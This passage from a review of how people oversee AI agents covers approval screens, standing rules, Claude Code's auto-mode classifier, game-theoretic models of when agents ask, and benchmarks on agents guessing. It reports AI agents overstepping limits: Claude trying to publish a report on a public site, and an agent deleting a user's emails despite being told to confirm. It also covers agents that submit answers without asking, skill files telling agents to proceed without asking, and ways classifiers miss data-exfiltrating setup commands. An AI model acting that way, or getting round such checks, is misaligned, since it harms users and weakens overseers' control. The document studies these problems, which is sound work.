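| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
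| Same facts, organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two screens contained the same facts, and the difference in unsafe approvals between them could be due to chance. When a violation depended on several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen, so a single sentence may be too short to explain how the steps combine.

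Better screens also take longer to read, and this matters more when unsafe requests are rare. If only 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and people behave as they did in the study, replacing the short description with the best screen would stop about three more unsafe requests. It would also cause about 58 more wrong refusals and take nearly five extra hours. That may be worthwhile for transfers of customer data, but it would be wasteful for every file the agent opens.

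The program that records events can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small language models as agents, it blocked every action it flagged or couldn't judge. This reduced successful attacks from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other, but each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

Hossain and colleagues suggest sending a person only the cases where the program lacks evidence. In a separate test of 240 actions, a person would have received 8 cases, but would not have seen 7 violations that the program passed as safe. The program detected 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps when its record was complete, but only 64% when some events were missing.

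### Rules written in advance

A user can settle many decisions at once by writing standing rules. Yan compared such rules with two other designs in a study of 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

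One group had to approve every action. In the second group, a model let some actions run and sent the rest to the participant. People in the third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve everything | Automated review | Own rules |
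|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve each action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated review group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the necessary actions.

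The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision for later. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. People approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically.

It is less clear why people in this group approved so much more when asked. The strictest participants may have written "never" rules, which would leave the more lenient ones to answer requests. That could explain the higher approval rate but not the lower share of overreach blocked, because the table also counts automatic blocks. Haste doesn't seem to be the reason, since this group spent about 9 seconds on each request, compared with 8 for people who approved everything. Perhaps writing rules made people feel already protected, but the study can't test this. People in all three groups said they felt highly in control.

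Requests fell from 18.0 to 10.9, but only about two of the seven requests saved came from people's own rules. The other five were for actions, such as changing a calendar entry, that were outside the four categories and so ran automatically whatever the user chose. The saving in total time was small enough to be due to chance, though writing the rules took only about half a minute and people would have to do it only once.

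People were reluctant to decide in advance partly because the categories were broad. A ban on spending would have stopped the lounge pass, but also the airport ride that the user had requested. Breadth can't be the whole explanation, though, because 23 of 35 people also chose "ask" for private information, where every action was overreach and a "never" rule would have blocked nothing legitimate. Choosing "ask" was still reasonable, because they didn't know what requests would come.

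The study covered one simulated day with no real money or messages. Yan added 19 people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was slightly larger (25.0 points) without them.

Developers often make the opposite mistake and allow too much. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that bypasses permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Narrower rules might help both groups. Yan suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the system could offer to allow them automatically and still ask about new recipients. For reversible actions, it could show a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

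### A second model as reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with a classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that it is now the starting mode on every plan for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Anthropic's announcement and an explanation by the security company Backslash Security together describe the following path:

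1. The user's standing rules apply first. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow almost any command, because they would let the agent bypass the classifier.
2. Reading files, searching code and editing files inside the project need no further check.
3. For everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, a fast filter gives a yes or no.
4. If the filter objects, a slower stage reasons about the action, which reduces false alarms.
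5. If this stage blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

According to Backslash Security, the classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the rest of the conversation. This should make it harder for the agent to persuade the classifier to approve something. Anthropic has since added information about the environment to the classifier's input, such as whether a repository is public. It has also added some "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. Users who want such an action have to leave auto mode or do it themselves.

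In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. If all the blocks were correct, people would still face far fewer interruptions than with manual approval, but Anthropic doesn't report how many were mistakes.

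Among the real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10.

The comparison lacks random assignment, and it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose that 63 sessions in every 100,000 contain serious harm in both modes, and that the safety systems flag all of them. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because agents that run for longer trigger more false alarms, the rate is 2.4%. The whole gap could therefore appear even if serious harm were equally common in both modes. The sample also includes only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

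The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence, since people and the classifier judged the same commands. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but objects in an August 2026 blog post that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of passing, an agent that tried three dangerous commands would get at least one through about 30% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the misses seem to depend on the command.

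Willison worries more about attacks than accidents. For example, the setup instructions for a software package might include a command to download model files before running the tests, using a tool that secretly copies the user's data. The command looks like a normal part of the setup, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could recognize the danger. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

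Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 attacks of this general kind, ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran without auto mode's checks, so the models resisted almost all the attacks on their own and the classifier had very few to catch.

In a different test, Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

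Yan's study gives a reason to let an automated reviewer block actions rather than only pass them to a person. In the automated review group, the reviewer sent people 10 of the 18 actions, including all seven cases of overreach, but people approved the overreaching actions 46% of the time. Blocking all ten would have stopped every case of overreach, along with three actions the user needed.

Claude Code's return to manual approval has the same weakness, because the human reviewer may miss most dangerous commands. But a person who has just seen three blocked actions has good reason to be suspicious, and may read the next request more carefully than they would after 300 harmless commands.

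### When the agent decides to ask

An agent may be able to tell that it is confused before anyone else can. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a system that relies on the agent to ask the human. At each step, the agent chooses to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the agent's proposed action or shut the agent down. Otherwise, the action goes ahead. The human cannot override an agent that chooses to act, because Overman and Bayati wanted to study what would make an agent ask voluntarily.

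Their main theorem is that, under two assumptions, an agent that gains by acting instead of asking can't make the human worse off by doing so. The first assumption is that the game has a shared score, Φ, such that

agent's value = Φ + a part that depends only on the human's choices

human's value = Φ + a part that depends only on the agent's choices

If the agent gains by switching from asking to acting, Φ must have risen, because the agent can't affect the other part of its own value. The human gains the same rise in Φ. The second assumption, called ask-burden, is that the other part of the human's value doesn't fall when the agent asks less, so the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. Together, the two assumptions guarantee that the human doesn't lose when the agent gains from the switch.

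The first assumption requires the agent's interests to match the human's closely. Designers can satisfy both assumptions by rewarding the agent and the human identically, but then the theorem is almost trivial, since whatever benefits one benefits the other by definition. Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker version for rewards that differ slightly. If each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.99, this bound is 400κ, so small differences could add up to a large loss in a long task.

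Under one set of rewards in the paper, both players lose 50 for a harmful action, 0.1 for each request and 0.1 each time the human oversees. If overseeing always prevents the harm, a request is worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4%. But the players can also get stuck with the agent never asking and the human always trusting it, because a change by either one alone would lose them both 0.1 and prevent no harm. An agent could similarly stop asking a tired overseer who approves everything, if it learns from experience that asking is pointless.

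Overman and Bayati's experiments avoided this outcome. They trained two copies of a language model, one as the agent and one as the human, on scenarios such as giving guests access to a smart lock. In new scenarios, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. The model playing the human never got tired, and the researchers had marked in advance which situations were risky so that training could penalize mistakes. The results show that models can learn when to ask, provided that someone can reliably identify the risks for them.

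### Agents that guess instead of asking

Without such training, agents are often poor at knowing when to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed three to five facts from each or made them unclear. One database task, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". An agent could question a simulated human, which revealed a missing fact only when asked about it. The agent had to resolve every gap to succeed.

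The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, and the share of gaps that it asked about:

| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, must ask | Database gaps found | Coding tasks, all facts given | Coding tasks, must ask | Coding gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
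| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. In database tasks, Gemini found more of the gaps, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. Claude sometimes submitted an answer even after identifying in its reasoning that it was stuck. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models guess more in programming because they can fall back on many common patterns.

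The benchmark is deliberately harsh. An agent that found each gap 80% of the time would find all four in a typical task only 41% of the time. A real developer would also helpfully answer many questions that the simulated human dismissed as irrelevant. Stronger models have come out since, but the low scores fit *ProSoftArena*'s finding that agents seldom asked for help even when they were failing.

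Agents often have to start work before they can discover what they don't know, so an overseer who wants good questions has to accept some interruptions midway rather than expect every question at the start. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database task but not explore the database, it found only 11% of the gaps.

Training can improve an agent's questions. Trinh and colleagues gave a smaller model 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and took away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. They also rewarded it for the share of gaps it found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming, and vice versa. This training teaches an agent to notice missing information, but an agent can have all the information it needs to delete a customer's account and still need permission to do so.

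### Instructions not to ask

Other people's instructions can also stop an agent from asking. Many agents load "skills", shared files that explain how to do a particular job. Sanko and Tian searched 1.53 million of them for instructions that change how much control people have. About 5.8% of the files contained at least one that loosened control, such as "proceed without asking the user", and 16.9% contained at least one that tightened it. The loosening instructions were mostly to use settings that skip permission requests (34%), to act without confirmation (27%) or not to stop (16%). About 70% of them had no conditions, such as applying only in a test environment.

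The instructions were more common in skills where mistakes could do more damage. Skills that installed software or ran commands with administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing such an instruction, compared with skills that had a similar amount of text about oversight. These skills didn't have extra instructions to be careful that would make up for this.

These figures are approximate, because a program did most of the labelling and in a test it found only 61% of the loosening instructions. Sanko and Tian studied only the files, so they can't tell how often agents obey the instructions. Many have an innocent purpose, such as letting a routine job finish overnight. But a user who installs a skill for publishing software may not realize that it also removes a check.

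Security scanners don't reliably catch instructions that loosen oversight. The better of the two that Sanko and Tian tested caught 46% of them, and only about a quarter of its warnings were correct. The scanners look for malicious content, and an instruction not to ask a person first usually isn't malicious. When Sanko and Tian asked the language model behind the scanners specifically about oversight, it caught 61%, and 71% of its warnings were correct.

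Correcting a few popular files could help a lot, since about 1% of the distinct instructions that loosen oversight accounted for half of all copies. But software should enforce the check for actions that must have approval. Claude Code, for example, doesn't let a project's own settings switch on auto mode or the mode that bypasses permission requests. Even an instruction that asks for more oversight can fail. Yan reports that the user whose agent kept deleting her emails until she reached her computer had told it to "confirm before acting".

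### Permissions that grow with a record

A company can relax its approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes doing this separately for each skill. The agent starts by observing. To move up a level, it needs evidence of competence and a person's recorded permission, but the system moves it back down automatically if the quality of its work falls. The shop's agent might answer delivery questions alone but still need approval for every refund.

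*Soei* (2026) describes a similar ladder for coding agents. At the lowest level, a person applies every change. Higher up, the agent edits files alone and people review only the claims the evidence doesn't support. Higher still, they review only a sample of the work. At the top, the agent can publish software within limits a person has set. If a new version of the model does worse in tests, the agent loses its level.

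In both designs, an agent's reliability determines how often people intervene. This can work when the overseer answers consistently. With such an overseer, Basich and colleagues' simulated delivery robot gained permissions until it no longer needed to ask for approval. A real agent's record is harder to trust because it may depend more on how closely the reviewer paid attention than on how well the agent worked.

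Suppose the shop lets its agent issue refunds alone once the reviewer finds errors in fewer than 1% of its proposals. If 5% are wrong but the reviewer catches only 13.6% of those errors, the recorded error rate is about 0.7%, and the agent passes. An inattentive reviewer is therefore more likely than an attentive one to give an agent more freedom.

As with the override rate, random audits by a more careful reviewer can correct this. The selection has to be random because other samples are biased. Checking only the actions that an automated reviewer flags misses the errors it overlooks, and checking only what the agent asks about misses the cases where it was confidently wrong. Audits are still needed after the agent gains more freedom, because approval requests no longer produce any record of its work.

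The shop would need about 300 random audits without an error to be reasonably sure that the agent's error rate is below 1%, because an agent that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 299 audits without an error (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). For a limit of 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000. If it audits 30 refunds a week, it has about a 79% chance of finding at least one error in the first week when the error rate is 5%, but only a 26% chance when the rate is 1%.

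A good record also applies only to the kind of work it covers. Three hundred correct refunds of £10 are weak evidence of how the agent would handle a refund of £10,000. For an action that could ruin the shop, even one error in 100,000 might be too many, and showing that the error rate is lower than that would take about 300,000 audits with no errors. A person should therefore continue to approve such actions, however good the agent's record is.

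Records go out of date as well. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's authority must always rest on current evidence, partly because agents don't face the threats to career and reputation that restrain employees. The problem is worse for agents that learn or change themselves while they work. Replacing the model also weakens the old evidence. If the shop audited 30 refunds a week and changed its model every two months, it would complete only about 260 audits of each model, too few to show an error rate below 1%.
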